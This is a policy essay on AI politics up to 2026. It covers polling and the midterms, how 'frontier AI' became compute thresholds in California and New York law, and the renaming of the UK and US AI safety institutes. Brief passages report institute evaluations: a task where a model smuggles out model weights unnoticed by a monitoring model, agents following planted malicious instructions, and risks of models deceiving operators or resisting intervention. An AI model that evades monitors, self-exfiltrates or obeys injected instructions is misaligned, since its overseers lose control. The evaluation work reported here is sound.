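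Few of these polls asked the same question before and after the resignations, so they offer little evidence that the resignations raised public concern. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does compare 2023 with 2026, and its results fit that explanation poorly. Concern about AI ending humanity rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals, and went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. A warning that persuaded people on its merits should have moved both groups somewhat. The question was not partisan in 2023, and it has probably become so now that a Republican president champions faster AI. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) shows the same split, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious.

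On the one question Quinnipiac repeated, 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, so the September warnings barely changed that opinion. Asked which they feared more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents, which extinction warnings in 2026 have mostly been about. People still turned general worry into a preference about policy. In the same poll, 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, and Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) reported that most voters in a Reuters/Ipsos survey wanted new regulations. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*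 (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all just before the midterm elections.

### What voters did in November

Opinions of this kind seem to have decided few votes. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, whose firm Cygnal polls for Republicans, said AI ranked last in its post-election survey of what drove people's votes, at 1 percent. Yet Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reports that a majority of voters told exit pollsters that data centres were a top issue for them.

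Both results can be right, because the concern people express about AI depends heavily on whether the question forces a trade-off. A voter who has to name what drove their vote will usually choose prices or the president, while one who can call several issues important will include a nearby building site. The Zurich experiments and the message test differ in much the same way.

Voters also acted on their opposition to data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that they voted against development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, and that large majorities told exit pollsters they did not want a data centre in their community. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) credits anger over data centres with helping the Democrats, and adds that well-funded groups favouring faster AI struggled to win races. Transformer's *What the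 blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judged that AI had not decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, although candidates backed by pro-safety groups did well.

This is roughly what Trippenbach and colleagues predicted. A data centre makes a stronger cause than extinction because it is nearby and visible, and people blame it for their electricity bills. But public warnings may have contributed indirectly. In the discussion that Mills reported, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, traced voters' frustration to their long-standing distrust of big technology companies. AI executives' own warnings about job losses and other risks had added to people's anxiety about the technology. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard less about any one danger than about a world "spinning faster" and slipping out of people's control. Ballot results don't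 reveal which of these motives voters had, since a resident who fears extinction and one who fears a higher electricity bill would both vote against the building.

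## "Frontier AI" and the laws written around it

"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Regulators, unlike people who warn of extinction, have to specify which companies must comply, and the label gave them a way to do so. In a little over two years, the term went from a policy paper to a California statute, and its meaning shifted from models that might be dangerous to models trained with more than a set amount of computing.

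### Where the definition came from

People were calling large AI models "frontier AI" as early as 2018, according to *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (Schneier on Security, 2024). When the British government built its 2023 summit around the phrase, the technology policy researcher Jack Stilgoe wrote that OpenAI had coined it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that the first proper definition he could find was in a 2023 paper written mostly by people outside OpenAI. Nerlich (2023) recorded the exchange.

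*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, defined frontier models as highly capable foundation models that could be dangerous enough to "pose severe risks to public safety and global security". Developers train foundation models on broad data and can adapt them to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. Its authors chose "could" because they wanted rules to apply during training, before anyone knew what a model could do. They wrote that no broadly capable model seemed to have such capabilities yet, so the category may have been empty when they proposed it.

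Seven of the 24 listed authors gave an affiliation with OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. On July 26, 2023, the same month the paper came out, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's announcement (Anthropic, 2023) defined frontier models as large models that can do many kinds of task and are more capable than "the most advanced existing models". The definition doesn't mention danger and, taken literally, excludes every model already in use. Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called the Forum possibly the first true AI lobby. Within a month, "frontier" had become both a term for potentially dangerous models and a mark of status for the leading companies.

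### The British taskforce and the Bletchley definition

In September 2023 the British government renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) quotes the government's definition of "frontier AI", which is almost word for word the one that Anderljung and colleagues had published two months earlier. The main change is that "pose severe risks to" became "severely threaten".

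The government had announced the £100 million in April, before it renamed the taskforce, so the new name did not bring the money. The taskforce's purpose did change. It was set up to help Britain adopt safe AI, but the minister's statement in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023) linked the new name to evaluating risk. Ian Hogarth, who became chair in June, wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report (2023) that without neutral testers AI companies would be "marking their own homework". By then he had spent 11 weeks hiring safety researchers, so the new name probably confirmed a change that was already under way. People joining the taskforce may have brought the phrase "frontier AI" with them, as Divya Siddarth, one of the paper's 24 authors, was joining on secondment.

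By the time of the Bletchley summit that autumn, the UK government was using a different definition. Its *Frontier AI capabilities and risks* defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models of the time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) kept that comparison and added some narrow AI that could cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately excluded narrow models because they thought more targeted rules would suit those models better. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that companies that signed safety commitments at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, also used the comparison with the most advanced models.

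Defining frontier AI by comparison with other models can give the opposite answer to defining it by danger. The best model in the world would qualify only under the first definition if it were harmless, and a dangerous model that had fallen behind its rivals would qualify only under the second. Diplomats could accept this because the declaration did not require companies to do anything.

### From a description to a number

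Anderljung and colleagues had warned that their definition of "frontier AI" was too imprecise for binding rules. In an appendix, they wrote that a better one should cover only models with a real chance of being dangerous, and should let developers tell before training begins whether the rules apply. The second requirement rules out a direct test for danger, since nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do.

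But developers do plan how much computing they will use, so the appendix suggested counting the arithmetic operations used in training, and gave 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) as an example of a threshold. In 2023 that much computing cost roughly $100 million. The count is simple, it broadly tracks what models can do, and any company that reaches the threshold can probably afford to comply. The main drawback, which the appendix acknowledged, is that training methods improve, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model each year, and models below the threshold become more likely to be dangerous. The appendix suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improved.

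Governments adopted thresholds of this kind under other names too. President Biden's October 2023 order required developers to report on "dual-use foundation models" trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses the label "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Under the Act, regulators presume that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

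Governments would therefore have adopted computing thresholds even without the word "frontier". The paper may still have influenced the American threshold of 10^26 operations, which it suggested three months before Biden's order. But that is a round number just above the largest training runs of the time, and two groups could easily have chosen it independently.

### California and New York

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The technology industry lobbied hard against it, as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* recounts, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. One of his objections was that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.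 He then asked a group of experts for a report, which recommended transparency. SB 1047's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, put the report's findings into a new bill, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Newsom signed that bill, SB 53, exactly a year after his veto.

The law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major modification. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer" and must publish a basic report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier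 developer". It must also publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

The legal definition of a frontier model does not depend on how dangerous the model is or how it compares with other models. An old model therefore remains a frontier model in law even after newer ones overtake it. The laws address danger only in the duties they impose, under which each large company sets its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

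New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with broader definitions. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 covered models that passed both the 10^26 mark and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models distilled from them, and defined large developers by what they spent on training. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it, and the final version, which she signed in March 2026, replaced these tests with California's. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

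The switch from spending to revenue matters for young companies. A start-up that has raised billions from investors, spent $200 million on training frontier models and earned $50 million last year would have been a large developer under New York's first version, but would have only the lighter duties under the final one. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) notes that most AI developers do not yet have significant revenue. The amendments also removed distilled models from the law, which made it simpler but exempted a cheap way of making a capable model.

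### A secret test in Washington

Trump's order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which he had postponed in May, returns to something like the original idea of danger. It tells agencies to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency uses to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

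According to Pompilio (*White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, 2026), the executive order's text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published the day after the cancelled signing. This suggests that Trump's worry about America's lead over China delayed the order but changed little of its text.

Because the benchmark measures what a model can do, a developer cannot avoid it by training more cheaply. But it covers only cyber capabilities, and because it is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible. Developers also cannot predict where their models will fall, although heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* notes that participants may ask the government about a model still in development. The order leaves developers with the uncertainty that Anderljung and colleagues wanted a legal definition to avoid, which is easier to accept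 when compliance is voluntary.

### One model under six definitions

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations.

| Rule | What counts | Is this model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | Yes, at three times the line |
| Biden's 2023 order (revoked) | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | No, at 30 percent of the line |
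| New York's RAISE Act, first version | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million, or distilled from such a model | Only if distilled |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version | More than 10^26 operations | No |
| June 2026 order | Classified test of cyber capabilities | Unknown until tested |

Suppose the company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, using another 8 × 10^25 operations. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the model counts as a frontier model in California, and will in New York from January. If the company earned over $500 million last year, it must also publish a risk framework. These rules apply even if the extra training improved only the model's writing.

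The company also has to do the counting. In *Thomson* (2026), a developer's report on its own models, the developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they achieved. For one small training stage, 16 chips, each with a top speed of 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, ran for 10,674 seconds. The developer assumed they achieved 30 percent of that speed, which gives about 1.15 × 10^20 operations. That share is the weak point. For the developer's largest model, shares measured during earlier training gave a total about 2.2 times as high as a flat 30 percent. The result, 4.6 × 10^23, was still far below the European line. But a company whose count came to 5 × 10^25 on the flat assumption could be over the American line on the measured one. No government has an independent way of checking such figures, according to *Hardware-Level Governance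 of AI Compute*.

### What the word suggests

In *The harms of terminology*, Helfrich (2024) urged people to reject the term "frontier AI", which makes building ever larger models sound like exploration and progress. Schneier on Security similarly complains that the idea of a frontier has given Americans "a permission structure for imperialism and exploitation". *A Frugal AI Framework for India* lists "hype" among the meanings people give "frontier AI".

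The associations of "frontier" are real, but they may have helped the people who wanted regulation. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts* reports that one person linked the word with colonialism, but also suggests that it is well received in Washington, at least among Democrats. The Trump administration has since used it too. A company can accept being called a frontier developer far more easily than the maker of a dangerous product. Critics who say the word licenses uncontrolled development also have to explain why it now appears in laws that restrict development, if only mildly.

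A more practical objection is that the category draws lawmakers' attention to a few future models and away from systems already in use. Stilgoe said the risks on the Bletchley agenda were "mostly imaginary". That was fair in 2023, when the category might have had no members, although Anderljung and colleagues had also asked for urgent action on current systems. The objection is weaker since the June order, which concerns cyber abilities that models already have. California also legislated beyond frontier models. Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after signing SB 53.

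The "frontier AI" category can also miss severe risks. The discussion of wording points out that less advanced models may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and that many more people will have access to them. California's legislators also found in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future and need more legislation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) adds that existing thresholds determine what developers must do but barely address who can obtain the capability afterwards.

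### The companies' part in it

Stilgoe also complained that the government had "let the AI industry set the agenda". The paper's authorship and the Forum's founding partly support his complaint. But the paper discussed licensing, which would have cost the companies a good deal, and warned that rules drawing on companies' expertise might favour them. Companies also did not act as a bloc. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 lists Anthropic as a supporter, two industry groups as opponents, and three more as opposed unless legislators amended the bill.

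The companies probably influenced the contents of the laws more than the label did. SB 53's findings state that the major developers already published frontier AI frameworks voluntarily, and the law mainly requires all large developers to do the same in a standard way. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into something the public can monitor and enforce. This is useful because a company can drop a voluntary commitment at any time, but it also means the law's requirements are based on what the leading companies had already chosen to do.

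### Did a narrow category make the laws possible?

Defenders reply that a law covering a few rich companies can pass where a broad one can't. SB 53's findings mention wanting to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes how the law's definitions cover only a select set of developers. By comparison, Colorado legislators passed a much broader law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024, then voted in 2025 to postpone it.

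A narrow category alone does not explain why SB 53 passed, because SB 1047 covered at least as few models and failed. The main difference is that SB 1047 would have banned the release of risky models, and SB 53 does not. New York also dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk from the final version of its law, along with an annual outside audit, and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A narrow category was probably necessary for these laws to pass, but mild requirements seem to have mattered more.

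### Whether the number still fits

Two trends are making the computing threshold a worse proxy for what it is meant to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing used for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about 20 months, so more models cross a fixed threshold every year. Meanwhile, the computing needed for a given level of ability keeps falling. If it halved every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations in 2023 would need about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of California's threshold.

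DeepSeek is the best-known case of the second trend. Its final training run cost $5.6 million, which would have bought only about a tenth of the computing needed to reach the American threshold, even if computing had halved in price since 2023. Yet the reasoning model built on that run rivalled OpenAI's best.

Developers can also move computing from training to use. A model that spends longer on each answer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, can match a model that needed far more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that thresholds based on training don't account for this at all. So falling training costs have made the category a worse test of danger. They have weakened it less as a way to identify the richest developers, because it relies largely on the revenue test for that.

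This is why reformers want to move the compute threshold in opposite directions. Anderljung and colleagues suggested lowering it over time to keep catching dangerous models. Some experts want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26 floating-point operations to keep the number of regulated models manageable. Others avoid numerical thresholds. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), for example, defines frontier AI by capability alone, taking into account the tools and permissions a model has. California must reconsider its definitions every year, with the first recommendations due by January 1, 2027.

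As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, which goes well beyond what California and New York require. Representative Lori Trahan's bill is called the FRONTIER Act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

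None of these bills is law, and none would override stronger state laws, although the White House wants Congress to do so. The definition matters much more for powers like these than for a law about publishing reports, because a company just below the threshold would avoid a possible ban on its product as well as some paperwork. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect after 18 months. If training runs kept doubling in size every six months, the largest would be eight times as big by then, so any fixed threshold in the bill would be out of date before officials first applied it.

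## From "AI safety" to "AI security" in government institutes

The British taskforce that put "frontier AI" in its name in September 2023 became the AI Safety Institute that November and the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The equivalent American body dropped "safety" from its name four months later. Both organisations continued under their new names, so readers can check what else changed.

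### Accidents and attacks

Engineers generally use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against deliberate harm. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) applies this distinction to AI, defining a system as safe if it avoids causing unintended harm and secure if it withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble it, so Alice attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message, which Bob recomputes and compares. This catches accidental errors, but Eve can change the message on purpose and attach a new checksum to match. To let Bob detect her changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. In the same way, a self-driving car can handle traffic well and still be easy to hack, and a medical system can keep its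 records secure and still give biased advice.

Under these definitions, bias is a safety problem. So is a model that evades its operators' control, because no outsider is attacking it. Misuse is harder to classify, because someone who gets a model to help make a nerve agent is attacking people with a model that may be working as its developers built it. Governments usually classify misuse as a security problem, but by security they mean national security and crime rather than protecting AI systems against attack.

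According to the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), English is one of the few languages with separate words for safety and security. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, so a Chinese ministry could not have made Britain's change by swapping a single word. Everyday German and Spanish also use one word for both.

### What the British government said it was changing

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, three days after an AI summit in Paris ended. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute's work "won't change". His department added in the same release that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" and would gain a criminal misuse team run jointly with the Home Office.

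Ten days later Kyle told MPs that the name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on", according to UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* quotes a department spokesperson who went further, saying that bias and freedom of speech had "never been priorities". If so, this is consistent with Kyle's statement, because the institute did not drop any existing priorities when it changed its name.

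The UK AI Safety Institute planned to test for bias from the start. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) listed four areas for early testing, and one of them, societal impacts, included biased outputs and systemic discrimination. Sunak had said the institute would explore all the risks, starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. One of the first case studies the institute published, in February 2024, tested for bias and found that a chatbot's careers advice depended on whether the user mentioned having wealthy parents.

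Still, bias was one item among several under one of four headings. The spokesperson was roughly right about how much it had mattered, but wrong to suggest that the government had never promised to work on it. Kyle was right that most of the institute's work would stay the same.

In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said that other programmes in his department dealt with bias, and named the Fairness Innovation Challenge. That competition had awarded a total of less than half a million pounds to four projects. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, told The Independent it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for such harms outside the AI Security Institute. The small total supports his doubt. This case of present harms losing priority is better documented than most of those cited by critics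 of extinction warnings, though ministers dropped bias in favour of crime and weapons rather than extinction.

### Research, grants, staff and money

The AI Security Institute published *Our Research Agenda* within three months of its renaming, and the trade association techUK (2025) summarised it on May 6. The agenda lists six risk domains, which match the 2023 areas fairly well. The table also includes work the institute lists elsewhere as research on solutions.

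| Area in the 2023 founding paper | Nearest equivalent after the renaming |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities: cybercrime, biology, chemistry, persuasion, disinformation | Cyber misuse; dual-use science; criminal misuse |
| Societal impacts: manipulation, privacy, democracy, bias, discrimination | Human influence; societal resilience |
| System safety and security: how well safeguards hold up | Safeguards |
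| Loss of control: deceiving operators, self-copying, resisting intervention | Autonomous systems; alignment; control |

Bias, discrimination and privacy do not appear in the short descriptions of the six domains. Criminal misuse is partly new. The 2023 paper covered cybercrime but not, for example, images of child sexual abuse.

The largest worry at the time was that the institute would cover only harms with a clear perpetrator. The Center for AI Policy warned of this, and compared it with worrying about who flies an aeroplane while ignoring whether the aeroplane works. But the institute kept working on other harms. Its 2025 agenda described a set of 50 tasks for testing whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, a model has to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) while doing a legitimate job, without another model noticing. This is a safety problem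 by Lin and colleagues' definition, and Kyle had told MPs in his letter that risks might come "from the models themselves".

The AI Security Institute did change how it described such work. It runs a grant scheme called the Alignment Project, but the first goal in its *Our priority research areas* is to stop AI systems from taking actions "that pose risks to our collective security". A few years earlier, researchers would have called this goal AI safety.

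Other grants look much the same before and after the renaming. In October 2024 the institute offered up to £200,000 per project for research on "systemic safety", such as protecting people from deepfakes and preventing AI failures in finance or healthcare. After the renaming it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund with the same per-project limit, for research on protecting critical systems from failure and preventing misuse, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute said its grant funding was more than £15 million.

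The institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and more than 100 in 2026. In mid-2026 its funding was £66 million a year, which is hard to compare with the taskforce's original £100 million because that was a single sum for the start-up period. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million that October without saying how many years it would cover. The new name probably contributed little to this growth. Hiring was already fast under the old name, and AI became much more capable in the meantime. The October package also included £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for cyber defence, so the institute's increase was part of a wider rise in funding.

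In July 2026 the UK government scrapped its technology department and moved the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Four months later the institute, despite having "security" in its name, warned Prime Minister Andy Burnham about a safety problem, the loss of control of AI. The warning came in a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They believed, though they "remain highly uncertain", that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques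 would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Burnham read the letter's conclusion aloud to a parliamentary committee and said he wanted a G20 agreement in 2027.

### The American institute

Soon after Britain announced an AI Safety Institute, the US Commerce Department set one up inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. The US institute already concentrated on national security in its first year. It and its British counterpart tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for biological and cyber capabilities before their release. In November 2024 it formed a taskforce with the Defense and Energy departments, among others, to do more of this testing.

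The institute's instructions to its partners dropped the word "safety" before its name did. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that NIST had sent the institute's outside partners a new agreement. The old version had asked them for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness". The new one left out all three and asked researchers to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". It also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin.

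McKay reported in *UK Rebrands AI Safety Institute to Focus on National Security Risks* that officials were already considering a new name for the US AI Safety Institute in February 2025, and noted Vice President JD Vance's remark about "hand-wringing about safety". On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that national security had for too long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for vulnerabilities and hostile influence in foreign AI, and to guard against burdensome regulation abroad.

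Much of the testing continued. In 2025 the centre found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Together, they could have let an attacker take over a session, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. In September the centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in which agents built on the most secure one were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. In early 2026 the centre began work on standards for AI agents and ways to secure them.

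The DeepSeek evaluation also had a part that the old institute would probably not have written. The centre measured how often models repeated misleading claims by the Chinese government, and DeepSeek's did so four times as often as the American ones. Britain had just ruled that judging such things was not its institute's job. The American centre kept working on bias, but it now looked for political slant, especially from China, instead of discrimination between groups of people.

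The instruction to stick to demonstrable risks is the other real difference from Britain. Loss of control, the risk the British directors wrote to Burnham about, is hard to demonstrate in advance.

### Summits and the network

International meetings went through a similar change, though the dates don't all fit a simple story of Washington forcing it on everyone else.

| Date | Event | Name |
|---|---|---|
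| November 2023 | Summit at Bletchley Park | AI Safety Summit |
| May 2024 | Summit in Seoul | AI Seoul Summit |
| November 2024 | Governments launch a network in San Francisco | International Network of AI Safety Institutes |
| February 2025 | Summit in Paris | AI Action Summit |
| February 2025 | Britain renames its institute | AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | The United States renames its institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
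| November 2025 | Australia announces an institute | AI Safety Institute |
| December 2025 | Members rename the network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
| February 2026 | Summit in New Delhi | AI Impact Summit |

The French government was using "Action" in the name of its AI summit by mid-2024, several months before Donald Trump won re-election. It chose the broader name because it wanted the summit to cover jobs, culture and investment as well as danger. India likewise chose "Impact" for a later summit that spent much of its time on the benefits of AI for poorer countries.

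The network's new name looks more like a compromise. It lists activities that almost any member could defend at home, and members whose institutes had dropped "safety" from their names could hardly go on meeting as safety institutes. Governments could still choose the old word, as Australia did well after Britain and the United States had dropped it. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026) gives November 25, 2025, as the date of the announcement.

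### One vocabulary in three sets of texts

Names like these matter more because governments mean different things by them. The most direct evidence is a January 2026 study by Guo and Zhang, which found that "safety" is associated with different words in American, European and Chinese policy texts.

The sources include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a 15-word window along the texts, recorded which terms appeared together in it, and scored each pair. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always appear together. In the European texts, "safety" appears in 1,626 windows and "health" in 975. The published figures imply about 7,400 windows in all, so chance would put the two words together in about 213. They appear together in 715, which gives a score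 of 0.52.

"Security" is the second-closest neighbour of "safety" in the European texts, at 0.32, but only the tenth-closest in the American ones, at 0.15. The best-connected term in the European network is "high risk", which triggers legal duties there. In the American network it is plain "risk", and in the Chinese one it is *anquan*. Guo and Zhang conclude that European officials regulate AI as a product to certify, American officials as a system to make reliable, and Chinese officials as something to keep socially stable.

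The American result rests on very little evidence. The analysis slides a 15-word window through the texts, so a word that occurs once appears in 15 windows. "Robustness", the closest neighbour of "safety" in the American texts, appears in exactly 15, as does "reliability", the second closest. Each word therefore seems to occur only once in those texts, probably in the same sentence. "Harm" shares far more windows with "safety" (147), but the scoring method favours rare words. The European result has much more evidence behind it, although "health and safety" is a stock phrase in European product law.

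The study also pools texts from 2023 to 2025. In January 2025 Trump revoked the American order it uses, so the study can't show how American usage changed when "safety" fell out of favour. It does support the narrower point that an agreement on "AI safety" between these three governments would need to define the term.

### Why the names changed

British ministers announced the new name together with a criminal misuse team, closer ties to the Ministry of Defence and the end of bias research. The same decision produced the name and these changes, so they don't show that the name changed the work. The name may still have had an effect later, by influencing who applies for jobs or which projects managers think they can defend. One would expect that effect to shrink the work on autonomous systems, but that work grew.

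Alternatively, the new name may reflect a change that had already happened. Ian Hogarth, the British institute's chair, said in the press release that its focus had been "on security" from the start. The founding paper had included both safety and security in its remit, and the joint tests with the Americans in late 2024 dealt mostly with weapons and cyberattacks. This explanation fits most of the British evidence and also the American evidence, since NIST had rewritten its instructions three months before the American institute was renamed. It does not explain why Britain changed the name when it did.

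A third possibility is that the new name protected the work from political attack. The timing supports this. At the Paris summit, Vance criticised talk of safety, and Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration. Kyle announced the new name days later. The Center for AI Policy noted that some people had come to connect "AI safety" with emotional harm, a highly partisan subject in the United States. The British institute had no legal power to inspect models and depended on American companies' goodwill for early access. Its American counterpart was in more obvious danger, as news reports in February 2025 said that planned layoffs at NIST could gut it.

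No British minister has given this as the reason. Kyle wrote that the name matched "public expectations", without saying how he knew them. But the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) still describes the government's field as "AI safety and security". The government would have little reason to keep using the word "safety" after the renaming if it had given up on safety.

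In Britain, the wish to protect the institute is probably the best explanation for the timing of the name change. Little else changed there, probably because the new name was catching up with work the institute already did. In the United States, the new administration did change priorities and used the new name to announce the change. The name may also have helped the centre survive by giving officials who disliked the word "safety" an office they could support.

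Britain's change of name made the institute's remit somewhat less clear. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* interpreted the change as a turn towards defence, while the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), which dates the change a month too early, says that it reflects "a broader mandate" covering both safety and security. Anyone who relied on the name alone could have reached either conclusion, and would probably have guessed wrong about the research on loss of control.

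## "Super Intelligence" as the official US name for AI

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the US executive branch's name for AI. The order relabelled the whole technology, whereas the institutes that dropped "safety" had relabelled only their own work. Researchers and campaigners already used "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than any person at almost everything, and some of them want to ban it.

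### A machine cleverer than anyone

The idea of superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

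Nick Bostrom, who had listed a badly programmed superintelligence among the existential risks, gave the word its standard definition in his book *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". A chess program that beats every human player doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. Bostrom allowed for any kind of machine, including one that thinks like a person but much faster, a large group of lesser minds that work together extremely well, and one that thinks better than a person.

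In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had helped make the film *Slaughterbots*, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. The introduction described superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is close to Bostrom's definition.

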